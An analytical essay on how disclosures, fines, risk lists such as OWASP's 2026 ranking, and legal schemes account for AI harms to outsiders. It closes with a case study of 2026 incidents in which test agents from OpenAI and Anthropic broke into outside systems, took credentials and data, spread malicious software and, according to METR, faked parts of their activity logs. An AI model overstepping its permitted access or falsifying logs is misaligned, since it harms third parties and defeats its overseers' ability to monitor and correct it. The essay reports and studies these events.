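*Are companies better off with AI?* (Song, Deng and Wang, 2024) examined 120 failures of AI services and found that they reduced the value of the companies involved. Small companies lost proportionately more. Accuracy failures had the largest effect, followed by safety, privacy and fairness failures. This order makes a company's losses a questionable guide to harm, since an unsafe product can do far more damage to its victims than an inaccurate one.

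*How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (2024), published in *Finance Research Letters*, gives a much larger estimate, with an average short-term loss of 21.04%. The sample is only five US firms, so one or two very large losses could account for most of that average.

*Signalling ESG Misconduct* (Muktadir-Al-Mukit, 2026) analyses 44,859 news items about environmental, social and governance (ESG) misconduct at US companies. Few of these will have involved AI, but the large sample makes the average more reliable. Share prices fell by an average of 8 to 12 basis points, or about a tenth of a percent, which is $10 million for a company worth $10 billion. They fell further when the incident was severe, was reported by an influential news source, or was of a kind likely to affect the company's finances. Investors therefore respond to how badly people are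 hurt, but a severe harm that no influential news source reports will probably cost the company less.

Investors may also anticipate such costs. Ceccarelli and Wang (2026), in *The Social Risks of Generative AI*, looked at share prices in the two weeks after ChatGPT's release. They excluded technology firms to study companies that use AI, and controlled for how much each stood to gain from it. Shares in companies with low ESG ratings did 4 percentage points worse than shares in those with high ratings. The difference came mainly from the social part of the ratings, especially privacy and data security, and was larger for companies more exposed to AI. Option prices suggested that investors had become more worried about sudden large losses at the low-rated companies, while analysts did not change their profit forecasts.

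This is good evidence that investors expected some social harms to become expensive. It is indirect evidence about outsiders, because an ESG rating is a proxy for how well a company manages AI, and the price reflects what investors fear losing. Customers whose data leaks can sue or leave, but the result does not imply that investors had also priced in the lost sales of a shop that can do neither.

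Allmendinger and colleagues also mention a finding by Jiang and others that share prices react less to an incident when the company had disclosed the risk beforehand. If so, a broad warning may protect a company's share price with very little effort, which could help explain why generic warnings are so common.

### Fines as a way of returning harm to the company

Private claims and investors both leave gaps, so Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that public authorities use fines to turn more harms into financial risks. The maximum fines they list are large:

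- Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, can fine an online service up to a tenth of its qualifying worldwide revenue, or £18 million if that is more.
- The largest online platforms face fines from the European Commission of up to 6% of their annual turnover worldwide.
- Companies that engage in practices banned by the EU AI Act risk fines of up to 7% of their annual turnover worldwide, or €35 million if that is more.

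A fine set as a percentage of turnover grows with the company, so a fine of several per cent would matter to any company's investors. Compensating 200 shops for lost sales, by contrast, would hardly affect Alphabet. An authority can also act for victims who are too numerous, too poor or too poorly informed to sue.

A company still has to consider how likely a fine is. A company with an annual turnover of €50 billion could face a fine of up to €3.5 billion under the AI Act, but if it puts the chance of the full fine at one in 1,000, the expected cost is €3.5 million. The authority can also fine a company only for breaking a rule. A careless statement that a shop has closed is not obviously a prohibited AI practice, so the size of the maximum fine would make no difference to the bookshop. For harms such as the concentration of power, Allmendinger and colleagues point to competition authorities,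 and note that AI safety institutes can evaluate models but cannot fine anyone.

Some cases suggest that legal and public pressure changes company behaviour. Meta shut down face recognition on Facebook eight months after a court approved a $650 million privacy settlement in Illinois. Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its vehicles after an accident in October 2023, and Snap added safeguards to its chatbot. Allmendinger and colleagues attribute these changes to regulators, courts or the press, not to securities disclosure. There are too few cases to judge how often pressure works, but they show that a company can respond to a harm without describing it to investors.

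### Private companies and missing costs

The filings exclude many of the companies linked to the most incidents. Of the 9,001 incidents, 6,771 involved no SEC-registered company. OpenAI was linked to more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet. The excluded companies with the next most incidents were TikTok, Anthropic and X. Five companies account for 76% of the matched incidents, which also share the incident databases' bias towards events that attract press coverage.

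*Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reporting requirement for AI incidents, modelled on a 2023 rule that gives companies four days to report material cybersecurity incidents. It also proposes reversing changes made in 2012 that let large private firms avoid public reporting. Together, these changes would bring in more companies and make them report specific events. But the proposal keeps the materiality test, so a company could still decide that the bookshop's loss was too small for investors to care about.

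European sustainability reports apply impact materiality, a test designed to include harm to outsiders. Researchers could compare these reports with the same incidents to see whether the missing social harms appear. However, none of the ten topics in the EU's reporting standards deals specifically with AI. Allmendinger and colleagues also cite evidence that companies using these standards are less likely to consider harm to affected communities material than harm to workers or consumers, so harm to outsiders may still be reported least often.

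Neither kind of report would show how much of an outsider's loss the company ends up bearing, because Allmendinger and colleagues observed what companies disclosed, not what they paid. An undisclosed incident may have cost the company nothing, or an amount it considered too small to mention. Researchers would need data on both the victims' losses and the company's fines, settlements, legal fees, repairs and lost customers for the same incidents. They would also need a sample that included incidents no journalist had reported, perhaps from companies' own complaint records.

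With such data, they could calculate what share of the victims' losses the company bore for each type of harm. They could then check whether those shares were similar enough for a ranking by the company's costs to put harms to outsiders in the right order.

To test whether pressure *causes* companies to pay attention, researchers could choose a harm that had recently become subject to fines in one jurisdiction, then follow companies that operated there and similar companies that did not. If only the companies exposed to the fines then spent more on preventing the harm, that would be much better evidence than a rise in disclosure that began everywhere after ChatGPT.

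## Whether the order and wording of categories change priorities

Allmendinger and colleagues counted far fewer undisclosed social system harms when they matched the same company filings to broader risk categories. Categories can change what a researcher counts, but it is harder to show that they change what a company works on.

Suppose the chatbot company's risk list starts with "legal liability" and has no entry for harm to other businesses. Someone who objects to that list could be making any of three claims:

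- **The list reflects priorities.** Whoever wrote it cared more about lawsuits than about shops.
- **The list changes priorities.** A new employee who learns the job from it will think of lawsuits first and may not think of shops at all.
- **The list changes repairs.** Engineers spend fewer days on false closure notices than they would have spent with a different list.

A list may reflect its authors' views but go unread, and an employee who is persuaded by it may have no say over the budget, so each claim needs its own evidence.

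### How OWASP ranked its 2026 list

OWASP's 2026 list for language-model applications is ranked, unlike MITRE's list of external harms, and OWASP has explained how it determined the order. The ranking is therefore useful evidence of what security practitioners consider important.

Earlier editions relied on practitioners' judgement. For 2026, according to the security vendor ReversingLabs, the project collected records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms. It built classifiers to sort the records, 6,639 of which had enough detail. The practitioners' vote counted for three quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one quarter. The project leaders did not want a single noisy year of data to outweigh the votes of hundreds of practitioners, but they gave the incidents enough weight to change an entry's rank where the two sources differed widely.

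| Risk | 2025 | 2026 | How the vote and the incidents compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection (input that makes a model behave in ways its developer did not intend) | 1 | 1 | First in the vote, outside the top ten on incidents alone |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | 2 | Close agreement |
| Excessive agency (more tools, permissions or autonomy than a model needs) | 6 | 3 | Close agreement |
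| Unbounded consumption (uncontrolled use of computing resources) | 10 | 6 | Rose because of the vote |
| Misinformation | 9 | 7 | Near the bottom of the vote, near the top on incidents |
| Improper output handling | 5 | 10 | Fell as other entries rose |

The other four entries each slipped one place.

The published weights don't fully explain this order. If OWASP had taken a weighted average of each risk's two ranks, prompt injection, which was first in the vote and at best eleventh on incidents, would have averaged at best 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5. Sensitive information disclosure, if it was second on both, would have averaged 2 and taken first place. Either prompt injection won the vote by a margin that ranks don't show, or somebody adjusted the order afterwards.

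Unbounded consumption climbed the most, rising four places. Mend.io, another security vendor, attributes the rise to practitioners who could now see the cost on an invoice. Misinformation, which often costs other people money, rose two places despite the vote. A critic of organization-centred lists would expect this pattern, but it rests on only two entries, and a vote for a risk doesn't show whose loss the voter had in mind.

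Mend.io also describes failures without an attacker as "the most expensive", but a count of incidents cannot support that claim. A hundred wrong answers that each waste a few hours may do less damage than one stolen customer database. If the incident data are sound, the gap between the vote and the incidents is evidence that practitioners underestimate how *often* misinformation causes trouble.

### Why the vote and the incidents disagree

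OWASP attributes the gap on prompt injection to a "defense effect", in which security teams work hard to stop these attacks, so few successful ones reach a public database. This is plausible, but it makes the vote very hard to refute, because many recorded injections would have confirmed that the risk was serious, and OWASP takes the small number as a sign that teams are preventing attacks. Invicti goes further and states that low counts mean the defences are working.

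Data on failed attacks would help test OWASP's explanation. The explanation would hold up if poorly defended companies suffered many more successful injections than well-defended ones facing similar attacks. If both suffered few, practitioners would probably be overrating the risk.

The choice of databases could produce both gaps. A vulnerability database mostly lists software flaws, while an AI harm database lists events that hurt someone, so false answers are much more likely to appear in the harm database. Suppose misinformation accounts for 1% of the records from vulnerability databases and 30% of those from the harm database. Misinformation would then make up about 5% of the 6,639 incidents if 1,000 came from the harm database, and about 14% if 3,000 did. Its rank could therefore depend as much on the mix of sources as on how often it occurs. OWASP could test this by ranking the risks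 separately for each database.

Inclusion rules have a similar effect. *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents*, a separate public dataset, includes published vulnerabilities, attacks that researchers have only demonstrated, and an entry for each test in a well-known vulnerability scanner. It excludes bias harms unless they also have a security element, such as stolen data. The bookshop's lost sales would probably not qualify, because nobody attacked or misused the chatbot. An analyst who relied on this dataset would find many more cases of prompt injection than of misled customers.

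Some of the 1,075 incidents that OWASP could not classify might also have changed the order, as might classifier errors. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot check of how well a language model sorts incidents, but the pilot used only ten incidents, one from each of MIT's seven risk domains and three more from the most common domains. A sample that small can reveal a badly broken classifier, but it is too small to show whether a classifier often confuses one kind of harm with another.

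Mend.io suggests that practitioners think of security as a contest with attackers and so overlook failures in which the model was wrong. Excessive agency is a partial counterexample, because practitioners ranked it highly even though it needs no attacker. An ambiguous output can be enough to make an AI agent delete files. Practitioners may instead undervalue harm caused by a person believing something false, such as a customer deciding not to visit a shop, because a security team cannot see it in its own systems as it can a deleted file.

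In *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽*, a Chinese-language post, the practitioner Eric (2026) describes writing down the three risks he considered most important before looking at the new list. He chose prompt injection, excessive permissions and revealing too much information. He missed misinformation, but he also missed poisoned training data and compromised suppliers, both of which can involve an attacker. He concluded that he had thought only about what happens during a single request to the model. This is one person's experience, but it suggests that failures without an attacker are not the only risks people overlook.

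Earlier lists may also have influenced the vote. Prompt injection ranked first in both previous editions, and misinformation ranked ninth in 2025. Practitioners who had trained on that list, or bought tools organised around it, may have repeated its order. If so, the vote partly measures OWASP's influence and cannot show whether lists reflect priorities or change them. OWASP could investigate this by randomising the order of the risks on the next ballot and asking voters whether they had used the previous edition.

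The practitioners may also be right. Advait Patel, a cloud security engineer whom ReversingLabs interviewed, points out that people voted on what worries them, which can differ from what has already gone wrong. Someone who expects AI agents to gain many more permissions next year has good reason to rank prompt injection higher than past incidents alone would justify.

Commercial interests are also a reason for some caution. Steve Wilson, who co-led the list, is also chief AI officer at the security company Exabeam (Constantin, 2026, *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is...*). In OWASP's announcement, a co-founder of Zenity, which backs the project, said excessive agency's place on the list "tells enterprises where to start". Companies that sell controls for AI agents benefit from that advice.

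Of these explanations, the mix of databases seems the most serious problem for the misinformation result, because it could create a gap even if practitioners had no blind spot. None of these explanations can establish how a list affects its readers, which requires an experiment in which people see different lists of the same risks.

### Leaving a category out

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) ran the classic experiment of this kind in *Fault Trees*. A fault tree is a diagram that divides the possible causes of a failure into branches. Theirs showed why a car might not start, with six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition, other engine problems, and vandalism) and a seventh for "all other problems". Participants estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch.

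Some participants received a tree with three of the named branches removed, so anything that belonged on those branches should have gone under "all other problems". The table compares what these participants put there with what they should have put, based on the estimates of people who saw the full tree.

| Participants | Branches removed | Expected in "all other problems" | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
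| Non-experts | Starting system, ignition, vandalism | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| Non-experts | Battery, fuel system, other engine problems | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| Car mechanics | Starting system, ignition, vandalism | 44.1% | 21.5% |

People mostly reassigned the missing failures to the branches that remained. When the branches for the starting system, ignition and vandalism were removed, non-experts' estimate for the battery rose from 26% to 43%. A company that removed outsiders' losses from its risk list might likewise not notice a gap, because its own losses would seem to make up more of the problem.

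The mechanics did better than the non-experts but still moved only about half of the missing share to "all other problems". There were few mechanics, so the size of their advantage is uncertain. *Probability Judgment in Medicine* (Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues, 1995) found a similar mistake among doctors estimating the likelihood of various diagnoses for a young woman with abdominal pain. Doctors who saw two named diagnoses gave "none of the above" an average of 50%. Others, who saw three more named diagnoses, gave those three and "none of the above" a total of 69%.

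*Probability and Category Redefinition in the Fault Tree Paradigm* (Hirt and Castellan, 1988) offers a more charitable reading, in which people may stretch the remaining categories to fit what is missing. Someone who sees no branch for ignition might reasonably file an ignition fault under "other engine problems". In a company's register, the bookshop's loss might end up under "reputational damage". The failure would at least be on record, but the manager would be looking at the company's reputation rather than the shop's sales.

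### Splitting a category

Fischhoff and colleagues also found that a branch seemed more important when they presented it as two branches. Fox and Clemen (2005) examined why in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*. In five studies, they asked people to assign probabilities to the same possibilities divided up in different ways. They suggest that people start by giving every listed category an equal probability and then adjust too little towards what they believe.

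A simplified version of the model is:

*estimate = w × (categories for this harm ÷ all categories) + (1 − w) × actual belief*

Here *w* is the weight given to an equal split across categories. Suppose a risk manager believes that half of serious failures mainly hurt outsiders, and *w* is 0.4. A scheme with three categories for the company's losses and one for "impact on others" would produce an estimate of 0.4 × ¼ + 0.6 × ½, or 40%. A scheme with one category for the company and three for outsiders (injury, lost income and violations of rights, for example) would produce 60%, even though the manager's belief is the same.

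Fox and Clemen found the bias even among leading experts in decision analysis, the field that teaches people how to make such estimates. The bias was weaker when people knew more about the subject. A company's staff know much more about its own losses than about outsiders' losses, so the layout of the categories would probably distort their estimates of outsiders' losses more.

Wording alone can have a similar effect. In *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*, Fox and Rottenstreich (2003) asked some people how likely it was that Sunday would be hotter than any other day next week. This wording suggests two possibilities, so an equal split gives Sunday a one in two chance. They asked others how likely it was that the hottest day of the week would be Sunday, which suggests seven possibilities and a one in seven chance. The questions mean the same thing, but answers shifted towards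 the equal split each wording suggested.

A company could ask half its staff to estimate risks using one set of categories and the other half using another. If the estimates differed substantially, the company should gather more evidence before using either to set a budget.

These experiments concern how likely people think an event is. Priorities also depend on how bad the event would be, so someone who underestimates how often outsiders suffer losses might still rank those losses first on moral grounds.

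### Putting a category first

Good evidence on order comes from *First Come First Served* (Fregnan, Braz and colleagues, 2022), which studied programmers who review each other's code. Review tools usually list changed files alphabetically, regardless of importance. In 219,476 sets of proposed changes from 138 software projects, files nearer the top received more comments, even after the researchers controlled for factors such as the amount of new code.

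They then ran an experiment in which 106 participants reviewed the same code. It contained two unrelated defects in different files, and the researchers varied which of those files came first and which came last. Position made no difference for one defect, but the odds of finding the other were 64% lower when its file came last. If half the reviewers would have found that defect when its file came first, only about 26% would have found it when its file came last.

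The order of a list also affects what economists read and cite. *It's Good to Be First* (Feenberg, Ganguli and colleagues, 2017) studied a weekly email that lists new working papers in an order unrelated to their quality. The first paper was about 30% more likely to be viewed, downloaded and later cited. Among the other papers, a lower position reduced views and downloads but not citations.

Order matters less when people already know what they want. Ho and Imai (2008), in *Estimating Causal Effects of Ballot Order from a Randomized Natural Experiment*, used California's practice of randomising the order of candidates' names. In general elections, being listed first had little effect on major-party candidates, because voters can learn most of what they want to know from the party label. It helped minor-party candidates, and in primaries, where all the candidates belong to the same party,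 it helped everyone.

By analogy, a security engineer with ten years' experience of data leaks probably won't prioritize them differently because of their place in a list. The order could matter more for an unfamiliar problem such as a false closure notice. But the effect may be smaller than in a long code review, where people get tired, because a list of ten categories takes only a minute to read.

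Readers of a numbered ranking such as OWASP's may work on the top entry first because they are following expert advice rather than reacting to its position on the page. To separate these two explanations, researchers would have to compare numbered and unnumbered versions of the same list, each in several orders.

### From judgement to repairs

There is some evidence, though more limited, that categories affect how people divide real resources. Fox, Ratner and Lieb (2005), in *How Subjective Grouping of Options Influences Choice and Allocation*, asked people to divide money between one international charity and several local ones. The international charity received about a fifth of the money when people divided it among all the charities at once, but more than half when they first divided it between "international" and "local".

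*Corporate Capital Allocation* (Bardolet, Fox and Lovallo, 2011) found that companies lean towards giving each business unit an equal share of investment, both in experiments with experienced managers and in the accounts of real firms. A scheme with three headings for the company's losses and one for everybody else's could therefore reduce the engineering time spent on harm to outsiders, as well as the attention it gets in meetings.

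A security experiment supports a more sceptical view. In *Less Is More* (2022), Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues had 150 participants, most of them experienced developers, review code that contained vulnerabilities. Asking reviewers to focus on security made them eight times as likely to find a vulnerability. Adding a security checklist, even one tailored to the vulnerabilities in the code, did not significantly improve the result.

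On this evidence, a sentence telling staff to look for harm to outsiders might have more effect than a carefully ordered taxonomy. But the checklist described technical flaws rather than victims, and the study didn't measure which of the reviewers' findings their employers then paid to fix.

OWASP's list can influence repair budgets in several ways. OWASP reports more than 10,000 downloads in the first 48 hours, although a download is weak evidence that anyone changed a plan. An appendix probably matters more, because it maps the ten risks to nine other frameworks, including those of NIST and MITRE. A company that must comply with one of these frameworks can turn a category into a required task, which would affect repairs even if the category changed nobody's opinion.

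The rank itself may have less influence. Eric describes a diagram in the 2026 list in which attacks flow inward towards their final impacts, and defenders work outward from the impacts they most need to prevent. He concludes that which of the ten a team should fix first depends on which impact its own system can least tolerate. A team that follows this advice would ignore the order of the list, but it would still have to decide whose impacts count. If it considered only impacts on the company, it would leave the bookshop out before consulting the list.

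Researchers could use the new edition as a rough natural experiment and check whether companies spent more on addressing misinformation after it rose to seventh place. The comparison would be hard to interpret, because the incidents that moved it up might also have directly persuaded companies to spend more. Improper output handling may be a better case. It fell from fifth to last even though OWASP widened its scope, and Patel attributes the fall to other risks becoming more urgent. If teams did less to address it without evidence that the risk had declined, the ranking would be a likely cause.

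### An experiment on harm categories

None of these experiments varied whose harm a category describes. A decisive experiment would give security and risk staff the same incidents, randomly assign them different classification schemes, and compare which failures each group chose to fix.

The researchers could write 24 short incident reports based on real cases. Half would describe incidents that mainly hurt the company and half would describe incidents that mainly hurt outsiders, with the two halves matched for the size of the loss and the difficulty of the repair. Every report would state both parties' losses in full. Otherwise, participants with an outsider-centred scheme might rank the bookshop higher only because they had read about its sales on their form.

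| Group | Scheme |
|---|---|
| 1 | Three categories for the company's losses, one for "impact on others" |
| 2 | One category for the company's losses, three for outsiders' |
| 3 | Two categories for each |
| 4 | No categories, only the reports |

In the groups with categories, half the participants would see the company's losses first and half would see outsiders' losses first. Everyone would classify the incidents, estimate how common each type was, rank the repairs and divide 100 days of engineering time among them. The form should not calculate a total score, because averaging could change the ranking without changing anyone's judgement.

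The main outcome would be the share of engineering days that went to incidents affecting outsiders. If that share typically varied by 20 percentage points between participants, about 100 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting an 8-point difference between two schemes. The researchers could detect a smaller effect of order, about 6.5 points, because pooling the three groups with categories would give them 150 people for each order.

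The estimates and the allocations need separate analysis. If groups 1 and 2 disagreed about how common outsiders' losses were but assigned the same number of days to repairing them, the categories would have changed the estimates without changing priorities. If both groups differed from group 4 in the same direction, classifying might matter more than the particular headings.

Allocating imaginary engineering days has no real consequences, so a company would then have to repeat the test with real work. It could randomly assign one of the schemes to each of its product divisions and count completed repairs after six months. Assigning whole divisions would reduce the risk that colleagues compare forms, but few companies have enough divisions for a precise result, so several companies would need to take part. The researchers should also record each division's budget and deadlines, because a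 manager who has already committed every engineer to a product launch can't get the bookshop's listing corrected that month under any scheme.

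## How the schemes classify the 2026 break-ins by AI agents

In the proposed experiment, staff would sort the same incidents under different schemes. A rough version can be done on paper with real events. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that AI models had broken into other organizations' computer systems during tests of the models' hacking ability. No one has reported injuries or damaged equipment. The victims lost control of confidential data and presumably had to pay for the clean-up, so classifying the break-ins tests whether a scheme built around outsiders counts such losses.

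### The victims and who noticed

OpenAI's models, running as agents that take many steps on their own, entered the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. According to Paubox's *OpenAI says its AI agent drove Hugging Face breach*, Hugging Face found unauthorized access to some internal datasets and several service credentials, but no tampering with its public models. The agents also downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report. A week after its first announcement, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the agents had also got into four accounts on four other services.

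Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes break-ins at three unnamed organizations. In the most serious, a model took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, a model took a security company's credentials and used them to get further into its systems. The third organization lost control of an online application. The count of three may be too low, because 15 outside systems ran malicious software that one model had published, and only one of them, the security company's, is included.

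| | Hugging Face | Anthropic's three organizations |
|---|---|---|
| Break-in | 11 to 13 July | From April |
| Who noticed | Hugging Face, which stopped it | Anthropic, on 23 and 24 July |
| Notice to the victim | 20 July | 27 July, but one was still out of reach on 30 July |
| Public disclosure | Hugging Face on 16 July, OpenAI on 21 July | Anthropic on 30 July |

Hugging Face noticed the break-in but could not tell whose model was responsible. The two organizations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed theirs. Anthropic began its review because of OpenAI's disclosure, so the two organizations learned of their break-ins partly because Hugging Face had noticed a different one.

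The law firm Lowenstein points out that in both cases the company that caused the harm held the main evidence and reviewed it only after an outside event. Hugging Face did spot the activity, contrary to the firm's claim that the victims in both cases missed it.

### The EU's "serious incident"

The EU AI Act defines a serious incident by its result, which an AI system may cause directly or indirectly. Sidhu and colleagues quote the four possibilities:

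- death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Besides the deadlines of two days for infrastructure and ten for a death, the Act allows 15 days for everything else.

Financial loss is not on the list, so Hugging Face's costs would count only as part of serious harm to property. That is difficult to argue when the intruder copied files and left the originals intact. One of Anthropic's cases might qualify as a breach of rights, because taking the several hundred rows of data might have infringed data protection law if they included personal information about people in the EU.

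The deadlines apply to providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. In 2026 EU lawmakers agreed to postpone the main rules for these systems from August 2026 to December 2027 or later, so the deadlines have little practical effect yet. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents without undue delay. *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025. The European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, days after the two disclosures.

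A voluntary EU code of practice, which both companies have signed, comes closer to covering the break-ins. It gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack, that involves their model. Neither company appears to have filed a mandatory report in Europe. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, both had voluntarily given documents to the Commission's AI Office, which considered them insufficient.

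### California's and New York's "critical safety incident"

California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. The law recognises four kinds of incident:

1. **Compromised weights:** someone gains access to, alters or steals a model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned), and this causes death or bodily injury.
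2. **Catastrophe:** a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. **Loss of control:** the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. **Deception:** a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, in a way that demonstrates a materially greater catastrophic risk.

The statute defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property from a single incident. It expressly includes cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, so it covers this type of event, but the break-ins fell far below the threshold. If each shop wrongly reported as closed lost $10,000, the chatbot would have to harm more than 100,000 shops to pass the threshold. Even then, a court might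 not count lost sales as lost property.

In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) conclude that only the deception category could cover the Hugging Face break-in. That category depends on whether the models deceived OpenAI, not on what Hugging Face, the victim, lost.

When Arnold and Llerena wrote their analysis in July, outsiders did not know whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, later reported that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. This is good evidence of deception, but a lawyer would still have to argue that the break-in demonstrated a greater risk of mass death or billion-dollar damage.

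On 10 August, before METR published its findings, Jonathan Snow of the state's Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold". The office later told Mission Local that SB 53 is not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable, which suggests that its view has not changed. Mission Local reports that the law did not cover Anthropic's incidents either.

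Neither company has announced a report under SB 53. The law exempts these reports from public records requests, so one could exist without the public knowing. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* explains that large developers must also send the office summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. A company could include a break-in in these summaries, but only if it considered the event relevant to catastrophic risk.

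New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and uses the same definition as California. Dropping the earlier version's billion-dollar threshold had a limited effect, because California's definition of catastrophic risk still includes that figure.

The earlier version might even have been easier to apply to the Hugging Face break-in, because it also covered a model that autonomously did something no user had requested, if the event was evidence of a greater risk of critical harm. A lawyer would still have had to show the greater risk, but not the deception.

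### The break-ins in four voluntary schemes

MITRE's entry on external harms can include financial loss to anyone, but it requires an adversary. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* reports that when Hugging Face first disclosed the attack, it knew an AI agent was responsible but not which model powered it. An analyst could reasonably have assumed that a hostile person was behind the attack. Five days later, OpenAI explained that the attack had come from its own tests. The analyst would then have had to stop classifying the attack under this entry or treat the agents themselves as the adversary, although Hugging Face's losses had not changed.

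OWASP's risk rating would have changed over time because it depends on the harm to OpenAI. A tester who scored the break-in before anyone traced it might have given 1 for financial damage, 1 for reputation, and 0 each for non-compliance and privacy. The average is 0.5, which is low. By December, after lawsuits and months of press coverage, the same tester might choose 3 for financial damage, 5 for reputation, 7 for non-compliance and 0 for privacy. That average is 3.75, which is medium. The tester would choose the 7 on the assumption that a court or regulator finds a high-profile breach of the rules.

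Harm to an outsider did become a problem for OpenAI, which partly supports the defenders of organization-centred ranking. But the score rose only after the harm occurred. A company that used the earlier, lower score to decide how carefully to isolate its tests would have given isolation low priority.

The OECD's monitor counts the break-ins by Anthropic's models as an AI incident. The reason given in its entry, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul*, is that the unauthorized access resulted in "harm to property and security breaches". This explanation is AI-generated and has no legal authority. The EU AI Act also covers harm to property, but only if the harm is serious.

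The entry lists businesses as the affected stakeholders and gives two harm types, economic or property harm and reputational harm. Anthropic did not name the three organizations, so their public reputations can hardly have suffered. The reputational harm was presumably to Anthropic itself, in which case the entry combines the victims' losses with those of the company that harmed them.

CSET's framework more clearly separates the harmed organization from the one responsible for the AI. Its annotators would record Hugging Face as the harmed entity, OpenAI as developer and deployer, and the clean-up cost as financial loss. The harm is also directly linked to the AI, because the break-in would not have happened if the agents had behaved differently. The case of the organization that Anthropic had not reached by the end of July is harder to classify, because an annotator would know that an intruder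 had been in its systems but not whether it had lost any money.

### Negligence and hacking laws

Hugging Face could probably prove that OpenAI was careless. OpenAI concedes in its technical report that, with hindsight, some early signals could have prompted a faster response, and in May a team at the company had noticed agents reaching the internet without permission. The obstacle to a negligence claim is that Hugging Face's losses were purely financial, and claimants can rarely recover such losses from a defendant with whom they had no prior relationship.

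In *AI liability enters the real world*, a commentary on the case, the English law firm Penningtons expects disputes to be more about who in the supply chain is liable than about whether anyone is. That is too optimistic for a victim who has no connection to the developer and whose only loss is financial. Hugging Face does have some connection to OpenAI, which publishes models on Hugging Face's site, presumably under the site's terms of service. Hugging Face may therefore have a claim for breach of contract. Anthropic's victims may have no such connection.

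Laws against hacking offer a better route. California's computer crime law, section 502 of the Penal Code, lets the owner of a computer system or data sue over unauthorized access. The owner can recover the reasonable cost of checking whether the intruder altered anything, even if it finds no damage. Under the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a victim can sue if it lost at least $5,000 within a year, compared with SB 53's figure of $1 billion, and the cost of responding to the intrusion counts toward the $5,000.

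These laws are difficult to apply because they require proof of what the company knew or intended. The Californian law applies to someone who *knowingly* gains access without permission, and the federal one requires intent. A non-profit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, sued OpenAI under the Californian law in September 2026. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports the group's allegation that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were out of control.

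The non-profit also relies on a law in force since January 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). Under that law, a company that developed or used an AI cannot argue in its defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The company can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable, or that it lacked the knowledge section 502 requires. OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit, and may question whether a non-profit can sue over a break-in at Hugging Face.

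A similar claim against Anthropic would be harder to prove, because Anthropic believed that its models had no internet access. California's older tort of interfering with someone's property would not solve the problem. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), the state's Supreme Court held that a former employee who had sent mass emails through Intel's system was not liable, even though Intel's staff lost time, because he had neither damaged nor impaired its computers.

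Public authorities can sue without having suffered a loss themselves. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general sued OpenAI to make it change its practices (Associated Press, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). The state alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested its technology without the safeguards and monitoring needed to protect the public (AFP, *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" (quoted in Stanciuc, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*, 2026). The event that led to the lawsuit was too small to require a report to another part of the state government.

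### The results compared

| Scheme | Whose harm counts | Does purely financial loss count? | Is an adversary required? | What follows for the break-ins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act's serious incident | Anyone's | Not by itself | No | A report if they qualify, which is doubtful |
| SB 53 | Anyone's, except that the deception category requires no victim | Only as property loss above $1 billion | No | No report required, according to the state |
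| RAISE Act | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53 | No | Probably no report for similar events after it takes effect |
| MITRE ATLAS | The organization's, its users' and the public's | Yes | Yes | An entry only if the agents count as adversaries |
| OWASP's risk rating | Mainly the company's own | Only if the company bears it | Its likelihood scores assume one | A low or medium priority inside the company |
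| OECD monitor | Anyone's | Yes, in practice | No | A public record |
| CSET | Anyone's | Yes | No | A record of financial loss |
| Negligence | The claimant's | Rarely | No | A claim likely to fail for most of the loss |
| Hacking laws | The owner of the system or data | Yes | The defendant must have known or intended | Possible compensation or a court order |

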